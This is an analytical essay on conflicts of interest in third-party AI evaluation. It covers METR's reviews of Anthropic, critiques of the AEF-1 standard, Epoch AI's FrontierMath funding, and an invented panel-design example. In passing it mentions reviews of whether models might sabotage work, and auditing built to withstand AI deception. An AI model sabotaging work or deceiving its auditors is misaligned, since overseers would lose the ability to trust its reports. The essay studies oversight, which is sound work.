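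Anthropic could still remove non-public information from the published study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the study on trust. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every evaluator should insist on that right, because readers can't allow for redactions they don't know about.

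It also helps if the evaluator sees what the company has removed from its own reports. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can tell the public whether the redacted one is misleading.

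*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's arrangements would create meaningful oversight. METR's record is partly reassuring. In May 2026, METR wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey the company had relied on. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

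A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about these disagreements. But neither finding required Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model. An evaluator's independence matters most when its verdict would be very expensive for the company, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have not yet included such a case.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common rules for these relationships in its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. Evaluators therefore wrote these rules for themselves, although they have published them for anyone to criticise.

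The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman did so in two articles in late 2026. The first was mainly about the evaluators' funding and staff, and some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. The second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examined that standard and quoted its main provisions on independence. The table lists those provisions alongside the questions they leave open.

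| Subject | AEF-1 provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2) | Control by one of the company's competitors |
| Equity | The evaluator must disclose ownership stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator (section 2.4(3)) | How large a stake is too large |
| Employment | The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor (section 2.4(5)) | Past jobs, finished consulting work and job offers |
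| Family | The standard addresses direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant | Shares held by a brother, sister or parent |
| Other conflicts | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4) | Who decides what is relevant |

In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum ruled out rewards that depend on the findings and asked for funding that would continue if an evaluator reached an unflattering conclusion. It also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and said redactions should have a time limit and cover only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. According to the Forum, AEF-1 has some early adopters, but evaluators still need much more to make their work effective.

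Bak-Coleman criticises the checklist using an invented evaluator, Andy, who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from his father's charity and receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this. That appears correct, but Andy would still break the standard's general duty in section 2.4 if he kept quiet, because each tie is a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation.

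Specific questions are still much better than a general duty to disclose. Someone who has to decide whether an old consulting contract is relevant can easily persuade themselves that it isn't. If they have to list all consulting work from the past four years, leaving the contract out makes their answer false.

### Recent jobs and job offers

The employment question has the most obvious gap. Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's disclosures, that one of the people who worked on the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, since the person did not yet work for Anthropic, but a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed the most important fact about that person's independence.

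METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks even though the checklist did not ask about them. But disclosure does not remove the person's incentive to please a possible employer. US federal law is stricter. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, officials who are negotiating for a job with a company generally may not work on government matters that affect its finances.

It isn't obvious which finding Anthropic would have preferred. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That might alarm regulators but please investors, and Anthropic was about to go public. An evaluator applying for a job at Anthropic would probably worry less about the estimate than about seeming difficult to work with, which could make them less willing to press for documents or argue over redactions.

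Bak-Coleman quotes a good test for such cases from METR's conflict policy. Staff should write down the full details of the conflict and of the person's contribution, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". An outsider probably wouldn't if the person had only cleaned up data before the job talks began, but many would if the person had helped write the conclusions while waiting for an offer. A useful disclosure therefore has to state when the talks started and what the person did afterwards.

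Bak-Coleman gives two further examples. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, and the company listed them as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. They later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. The first case looks more serious, because the researcher was judging a model whose safety work they had contributed to. Neither researcher would have had a current job at OpenAI to declare.

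He compares AEF-1 with scientific journals such as *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The comparison is fair, but such journals mostly require disclosure and still publish the paper. An AI evaluator could follow the same approach for old jobs and be stricter about recent ones:

- Staff disclose any job or paid work for the company or its competitors in the past four years.
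- They don't evaluate a company within a year of leaving it, or a model they helped to build or test for its developer.
- They tell their manager as soon as they begin talking to the company about a job, and stop work on the evaluation that day.

The last rule could delay a small team's work. If one of six people leaves halfway through an eleven-week project, the others may not be able to finish on time. The evaluator could let the person who leaves hand over notes and answer factual questions. Its contract with the company could allow extra time and forbid the company to recruit from the team until some months after publication. The company should bear part of this burden, since it knows whom it is trying to hire.

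### Competitors, relatives and donors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One of the four, Goodfire, raised money from Anthropic in April 2025, so OpenAI's main competitor may partly own one of OpenAI's evaluators.

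Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment but don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, though section 2.2 would not forbid the arrangement.

Goodfire might be hard on OpenAI to please Anthropic, its shareholder, or easy on OpenAI to win more work. OpenAI would also want to be sure that its secrets didn't reach Anthropic. If Anthropic held a 2% stake with no board seat and no right to confidential information, disclosure would be enough. If it owned 25% and appointed a director, OpenAI should choose another assessor. AEF-1 would be stronger if it barred competitors, as well as the company under test, from controlling the assessor.

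Bak-Coleman cites the rules of the two main professional bodies for American heart specialists, which let someone with a tie to a competing product discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could likewise let a tester with shares in a competitor explain a technical result, and have colleagues write the conclusion.

The family provision is too narrow, for the same reasons that the federal rules on relatives are, and AEF-1 names only direct equity. A tester whose sister runs the company's safety team would have to remember the general duty to disclose, so the evaluator's own form should include a specific question about such ties.

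Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his first article he argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that then create supposedly independent evaluators. He expected people to reply that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold their shares, but he argued that the structure matters more than any individual's actions.

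The replies are stronger than that suggests, because a donor who has given up the shares no longer gains when they rise, and a body that treated this donor like a current shareholder would give nobody a reason to sell. But Bak-Coleman is right that the public can't tell which donors still hold shares unless evaluators disclose their main donors' AI holdings, and AEF-1 should require this.

Such chains can be very long. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving. He suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing who at RAND made the decision and whether Coefficient took part. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a sensible use of a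 small part of its budget.

### The hope of being invited back

Declaration forms can't deal with an evaluator's interest in being invited back. Every evaluator that wants to test the company's next model has this interest, so disclosing it would not help readers choose between them. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 can't solve this problem, but better contracts could reduce it.

An evaluator with a three-year agreement has less to fear from one critical report than an evaluator that needs a new invitation for each model. The agreement could require the company to give written reasons if it ends access early, and let the evaluator publish them. The Forum's letter calls for evaluators to have direct communication with company boards, which would make it harder for an annoyed manager to quietly remove one. It also recommends that companies use several evaluators and let them explain where their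 conclusions differ. If one found a serious fault and soon lost its access, the others would at least know what had happened.

Anthropic has begun working with more evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. But having more evaluators makes the company less dependent on each one, so it could find it easier to drop a critic. The contracts therefore need to protect each evaluator separately.

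### FrontierMath and the funder that Epoch AI couldn't name

An evaluator can also sign away its right to disclose its funding. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians and presented in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

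In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. Epoch had told some contributors, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying for the work, and it had not named the company. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

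There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company that has the answers to a test and announces its own score is asking people to trust it, and in December most people didn't know they were trusting OpenAI in this way. Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to help if they had known who would receive their work.

Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch promised to be open with them from the start in future, and published more detail about who owned the problems and who could see them. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, to check whether a model did as well on those as on the others.

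When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. The difference from the December result shows why an evaluator should run the test itself and publish the conditions. It doesn't prove that the December result was dishonest, because the released model was different and OpenAI may have used much more computing power in its own test.

This could have happened without anyone at Epoch owning OpenAI shares. The problem was in the contract, and Epoch could have prevented it by refusing any term that stopped it from naming its funder. A company that insists on keeping its funding secret until a product launch can pay for private research, but neither side should present the result as an independent test.

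### Who should pay for evaluations

Each source of money creates a different dependence, and some are easier to manage than others.

| Source of money | Whom the evaluator may want to please | A useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company | The company that hires it | A fixed fee and a contract that the company can't easily end |
| Philanthropy | Donors, who may own AI shares | Several donors, with their AI holdings disclosed |
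| A pooled industry fund | The companies as a group | Compulsory payments and an independent board |
| Government | Ministers, who may want the industry to grow | A multi-year budget and the right to publish |
| Assigned auditors, paid centrally | Whoever makes the assignments | Random choice and checks on the auditors' accuracy |

**Company fees.** Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and the American energy company Enron is the standard example of the risk. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies pay their auditors, but it banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors. It also requires the lead partner to change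 every five years, and members of the audit team generally have to wait a year after auditing a company before taking a top finance job there.

The ban on other services is relevant to AI because several evaluators also run commercial businesses. Accenture sells advice to companies that use AI, and Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, offers a product called Watcher. Neither business is improper, but each evaluator should publish how much business it does with the company it evaluates. The Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator that does other significant business with that company.

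Philanthropic donations let METR work without charging fees, but they leave it dependent on a few foundations. A plan published by Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for evaluation on a larger scale. Donors may also lose interest just as models become more dangerous. Philanthropy is still probably the best way to fund work on new evaluation methods, since a company has little reason to pay someone to invent a test that its models might fail.

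The same plan proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies, would organize the initial funding from its founding members. If five companies each contributed $10 million and one withdrew because of a critical report, an evaluator with a $2 million grant would lose $400,000, assuming the fund spread the loss evenly. If that company had been funding the evaluator directly, the evaluator would have lost the full $2 million.

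The fund would protect evaluators less well when their criticism annoys all five companies, such as a finding that nobody's safeguards work. Choosing the Frontier Model Forum makes this worse, because its report on outside assessments describes them as something its members use "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), so the companies decide when they want one. Financial auditing has a better model. Sarbanes-Oxley created a board to inspect auditors and funded it through compulsory fees on listed companies, which can't stop paying if they dislike an inspection.

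A government-funded institute doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, and the law can give it access that a company can't withdraw. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do so. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission) summarises a workshop held by the Commission's AI Office on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be. But governments have their own interests. A minister who has promised to attract AI investment may not welcome a report that a local company's model is unsafe, and a new government can cut the institute's budget.

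The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and many auditors falsely reported that a factory had met the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

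The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether an AI model might deceive its developers. Even so, the result suggests that auditors' honesty depends a great deal on who chooses and pays them, and any declaration form would probably have less effect.

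### What the 2026 proposals would change

Several organisations now want to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The body could also assign evaluators to companies, much as the regulator did in Gujarat.

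Other proposals concern what evaluators should do once they have access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the result. This would make it harder for evaluators to avoid awkward questions, provided the developer doesn't choose which claims they test. Supporters of frontier AI auditing have suggested four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. Labeling each evaluation with its level would help readers distinguish METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 from its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

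The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed new system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might answer every complaint by pointing to a certificate that covered only a narrow set of tests. If evaluators ran the accrediting body themselves, its members could set requirements that they already met and new competitors did not.

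The shortage of evaluators limits the use of random assignment. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and far fewer who could lead an assessment of a leading company. If only three organisations can test for a particular danger, and one has a competitor as a shareholder while another is in talks to sell the company software, only one is left to choose. Repeat tests are more practical in a small field. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, is developing shared methods that could make such tests easier to repeat.

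Suppose a clearinghouse assigns METR to a company for two years and pays METR from compulsory fees. Each year the clearinghouse picks a tenth of METR's tests and has a government institute repeat them without seeing METR's results. If the institute finds more dangerous behaviour than METR did, the clearinghouse asks both to explain the difference and publishes their explanations. The company can complain about METR's conduct but can't end the assignment, and METR can apply for its next assignment without a reference from the company.

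## Running a panel when most experts have a tie: a worked example

A scientific panel can face the same shortage as a clearinghouse that assigns evaluators, because most of the people who know enough may have a tie. Medical bodies used to rely mainly on disclosure. The cardiologist James Kirkpatrick, who had studied conflicts among people who write treatment guidelines, told American Medical News (2011) that organisations were starting to go further. Some excluded people with conflicts or made them divest, while others took away their vote or used them as outside advisers. The last two options let a panel keep some of the expert's knowledge.

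### Taking part without a vote

The European Medicines Agency (2024) has a role called "expert witness" for experts with conflicts of interest. Under the policy in force since May 2025, anyone who works for a drug company or owns shares in one generally can't take part in the agency's work. But if only a few people have the expertise a committee needs, and all of them have conflicts, the agency may invite them to give written or oral testimony. Witnesses can't join the committee's discussions or help it reach conclusions. Those who testify in person attend only while the company whose product is under review is present, and the company can question them. An AI panel could copy this last rule when it hears from a competitor's employee.

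There is little evidence on how well the expert witness role works. The European Patients' Forum (2024) welcomed it but asked for clearer criteria on when the European Medicines Agency would use it. The agency's annual report on independence, *2025* (2026), gives figures on its scientific experts but not the number of expert witnesses.

The same report gives some evidence on whether stricter rules drive experts away. EFA (2025), a European patients' organisation, had warned that the new policy could exclude patients who had also advised companies. When the policy took effect, only four committee or group members had an interest incompatible with membership, and all four gave up the interest to stay. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out anyone who decided not to apply.

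The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC), whose voting rule Bak-Coleman cites, let committee members with ties discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Their current rules, *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), also bar company employees from the committees that write treatment guidelines and require at least 51% of each committee to have no relevant tie.

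The two organisations also check that members follow the rule. Members vote confidentially in writing, and vote again on any recommendation that changes after outside review. The chair and a staff adviser check that the right people abstained, and the published guideline lists the recusals by author and section. Every six months, staff search a federal database of company payments to doctors for undeclared ties. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest* set a similar voting rule and also required members to announce their ties aloud before joining a discussion.

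A member without a vote can still persuade everyone else, as reviewers do in Li's theoretical model of grant decisions. The heart organisations let the chair ask anyone who seems to have undue influence to leave, but in AI safety the chair may be that person's friend. The European approach limits influence better, but the committee loses some information. A witness who has left can't correct its later mistakes. An AI safety panel could reduce that loss by sending the witness written questions and keeping the answers on file.

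### The National Academies' exception

The US National Academies sometimes go further and make a conflicted expert a full member of a study committee. The legal basis is the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, which limits federal agencies' use of the Academies' advice. When an agency commissions a study, the Academies must make their best efforts to keep people with relevant conflicts off the committee. They may make an exception only if they decide the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly.

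The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* describes such exceptions as rare. It treats a current job or paid advisory role as a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect the company's finances. The same test applies to investments, including those of a spouse or domestic partner, but the form excludes any asset worth less than $15,000.

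The National Academies made exceptions for four members with unavoidable conflicts of interest on the committee for *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023). They included IBM's science leader for AI in healthcare and an executive at Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Academies explained each exception the same way, saying that the committee needed the person's expertise and that they could not find anyone equivalent who was available and had no conflict. That may well be true, but the notice doesn't include how many people they approached or what each of the four knew that other candidates didn't.

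The exception also depends on how well the Academies identify conflicts, and critics have repeatedly found ties that readers didn't know about. In the mid-2000s CSPI, a consumer group, examined a sample of Academies panels and found that nearly one in five scientists had direct financial ties to companies with a stake in the outcome, according to The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies*. A later analysis by Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab found that at least six of the 20 members of a panel on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts. The panel's report had disclosed none of them, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. The Academies initially called the analysis unfair but soon began revising their policy, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.

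In 2021, after a 14-member National Academies committee advised Congress not to make drug companies repay the cost of medicine left over in oversized vials, the watchdog POGO examined the members' ties to the industry. Two members had declared unavoidable conflicts. POGO found that at least seven others had current or past ties to drug companies that the committee's report didn't mention, so a majority of the committee had some tie to the industry. The Academies' rules don't disqualify people for past ties, but readers needed to know about those ties to take them into account.

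Disclosure seems to have improved in at least one recent study, a climate report. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reports that some of its authors disclosed their investments in fossil fuel companies.

Readers can miss a tie even when a report discloses it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had 12 authors. According to their biographies, one leads an AI platform at Microsoft, another advises Microsoft on data privacy, and a third heads Google DeepMind's tests of language models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. For the third, the member list at the front of the report gives only a university. These jobs aren't necessarily conflicts under the Academies' test, which depends on whether the study could directly affect the companies' finances. The list should still include them, because many readers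 won't reach the biographies, which are in an appendix.

### Choosing a rule for an invented panel

The following case is invented. A government asks a panel of 12 to assess the safety tests that five leading AI companies run on their own models. It finds 60 qualified people and sorts them by their strongest tie:

- 15 have a job at one of the companies or own its shares.
- 12 live with or are married to someone who does.
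- 21 receive their pay from a donor who owns shares in one or more of the companies.
- 12 have no tie.

If half of the people it invites accept, three possible rules give very different results.

| Who can't be a voting member | People left to invite | Expected acceptances | Acceptance rate needed to fill 12 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a tie | 12 | 6 | 100% |
| The first two groups | 33 | About 16 | 36% |
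| The first group only | 45 | About 22 | 27% |

The strictest rule would leave half the seats empty. The loosest would give the government the most choice, but it would let someone vote on the work of a company that employs their spouse. The government can avoid that risk by barring the first two groups, which should still leave enough people. If each of those 33 people had an independent 50% chance of accepting, the panel would have about a 96% chance of filling its 12 seats.

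That figure is probably too optimistic, because something like low pay or a tight deadline could put everyone off at once. If only a third accepted, the panel would have 11 members. The government could then ask people whose only tie is a shareholding to sell it. The American heart organisations treat a tie through listed shares as over once the person sells them. Former employees might still need a cooling-off period.

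The totals also don't show differences in expertise. Suppose only three of the 60 can properly judge tests for biological weapons, and all three work for AI companies. The government could have 16 acceptances and still lack that expertise, so it has to find a way to consult those three people without making them members.

### Seating the panel

The government bars the first two groups from voting. Six people with no tie agree to serve, along with ten whose pay comes from a donor. If the government filled the other six seats with donor-funded researchers, half the panel would have no tie, just short of the heart organisations' 51%. Instead it chooses four donor-funded researchers and brings in two people from outside the field, a statistician and an aviation accident investigator. Eight of the 12 voting members now have no tie.

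The four donor-funded researchers should not all depend on the same donor. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers their standing oversight boards, warns that other members may defer too much to an employee of an organisation that sponsors the Academies' work. It says the risk is greater when the employee is senior or the Academies rely heavily on the sponsor. For similar reasons, the government passes over a researcher who also helps run a donor's grant programme.

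It then gives every participant a role for each type of decision.

| Participants | Findings about testing in general | Ratings of individual companies |
|---|---|---|
| Six experts with no tie and two outsiders | Discuss and vote | Discuss and vote |
| Four donor-funded researchers | Discuss and vote | Discuss without a vote |
| Two experts who live with or are married to company staff | Discuss without a vote | Written evidence only |
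| Three company employees | Written evidence only | Written evidence only |

The four donor-funded researchers don't vote on any company's rating, because a low rating could benefit a donor who owns shares in a competitor. Letting them vote on general findings is a compromise, since a recommendation for the whole industry could also affect the donor's shares. But any gain would go to the donor rather than the researcher, and without these four, only six specialists would vote. The ethics officer can still restrict any of them who has a closer personal tie.

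The two experts with a partner or housemate at a company can help the panel understand testing methods, but they leave before it discusses individual companies. The three employees write down what they know about tests for biological weapons, and the other companies can reply. All of them declare their interests, as any witness should. POGO complained that the Academies' report on drug waste relied heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor without mentioning that drug companies partly funded his programme.

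Before finalizing the appointments, the government publishes everyone's proposed role, employer and main donors, and allows 20 days for comments. The Academies also invite comments for 20 days, but according to POGO they don't usually mention potential conflicts in their announcements, which the public most needs to know about at that stage.

The statistician can tell whether a company ran a test often enough to support its claim. Suppose the company tried 50 times to make a model give dangerous instructions, and the model refused every time. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, or about 6,000 failures in 100,000 similar attempts. The accident investigator can judge whether staff report near misses and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release. Neither outsider can easily tell whether the testers used the best available methods of getting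 past the model's safeguards, so they have to rely on the specialists for that.

Outsiders can also help with questions that technical knowledge can't settle, such as how much risk is acceptable. The heart organisations planned to add patients to their guideline committees, partly because patients' preferences matter more where evidence is lacking, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2013). A member of the public could play a similar role on an AI panel.

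The statistician chairs the panel. The heart organisations choose chairs mainly for their ability to run a group and build consensus, and don't require expertise in the topic. A chair from outside the field is also less likely to be friends with someone they need to send out of the room.

### Recounting an 8–4 vote

Six months later the panel votes on whether governments can rely on the companies' own tests without outside checks. Eight members vote yes and four vote no. All four donor-funded researchers vote yes, so without them the vote would have been 4–4.

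To recount any vote, the secretary subtracts the votes of members with ties from both sides. If the majority disappears, the result depended on those members. A 9–3 vote with the same four people in the majority would become 5–3, and the finding would not have depended on them. In the 8–4 case, the report needs to include a statement such as this:

> Eight members supported this finding and four opposed it. Four of the eight receive their pay from donors who own shares in the companies. Without their votes, the result would have been 4–4.

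As with the FDA votes, this doesn't mean the money changed anyone's vote. Four members picked at random from the 12 would all have been in the majority 14% of the time. Readers can judge the result better if the report also gives each side's reasons.

Before it votes, the panel should decide how to treat a result that depends on the votes of members with ties. It could find the companies' tests good enough only if a majority of the whole panel and a majority of the members without ties both agree. That would let four members block the other eight. This is a serious drawback, but probably worth accepting for this question, because wrongly telling governments to rely on a weak test could do far more harm than asking for an unnecessary check. On less dangerous questions, the panel could let the majority's finding stand and publish a recount that leaves out the members with ties.

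Publishing both counts would also reveal how the four researchers voted, even though the ballots were secret. The chair therefore has to warn them when they join. A panel that works only by consensus has no votes to recount, so it should hold a formal vote on at least its main findings.

### Signs that the policy is failing

Blank forms are the easiest warning sign to spot, but the government should look for them among the candidates rather than the members, most of whom it chose because they had no ties. Of the 60 candidates, 48 have a tie, so about 80% of their forms should list something. If most come back blank, the form may contain the wrong questions. At the European Medicines Agency, the number of experts with indirect interests rose from 403 in 2024 to 971 in 2025, mainly because the new policy required them to declare affiliations with universities, hospitals and other research organisations.

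Someone also has to check the experts' forms. The agency compares each new expert's form with their CV, and in 2025 it found errors in 46 of 934 forms, or 4.9%. Fifteen of these left out a recent job, consultancy or research role listed on the CV. At that rate, a panel of 12 would have about a 55% chance of having no errors, so finding none on one panel proves very little. But if a body checks hundreds of forms and never finds an error, it is probably not checking them properly.

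The agency also audited a random sample of 225 members and found 23 problems, including 17 cases where forms didn't match the person's CV or an earlier form. It concluded that none of these had let a conflicted expert take part, though it was auditing its own work. A few errors that staff find and correct suggest that the checks are working. If journalists or watchdogs keep finding serious ties first, as POGO did with the drug waste committee, that is a much worse sign.

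A waiver that gives no reasons is a clear failure under any legal test, but one that gives boilerplate reasons isn't much better. A reader can check the reasons by swapping the names of two people who received waivers. If the explanations still make sense, they probably don't explain why the panel needed either person. The Academies' explanation for their four exceptions fails this check.

Recusals should appear in the minutes about as often as the members' ties would predict. The invented panel rates five companies, and four members can't vote on any of them, so the minutes should record 20 recusals. If they record only three, either members voted when they shouldn't have or the secretary didn't write the recusals down. If they record none, the panel may have dropped the company ratings so that nobody would have to recuse themselves. That would be worse than a record-keeping mistake, because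 the conflict rules would have changed what the panel was willing to investigate.

Another check is to look at members' next jobs. Two of the European agency's experts reported in 2025 that they intended to join drug companies, and the agency immediately barred them from its work. If three of the invented panel's members joined AI companies within a month of its report and none had mentioned job talks, the government should find out when the talks began and which votes the members took part in afterwards.
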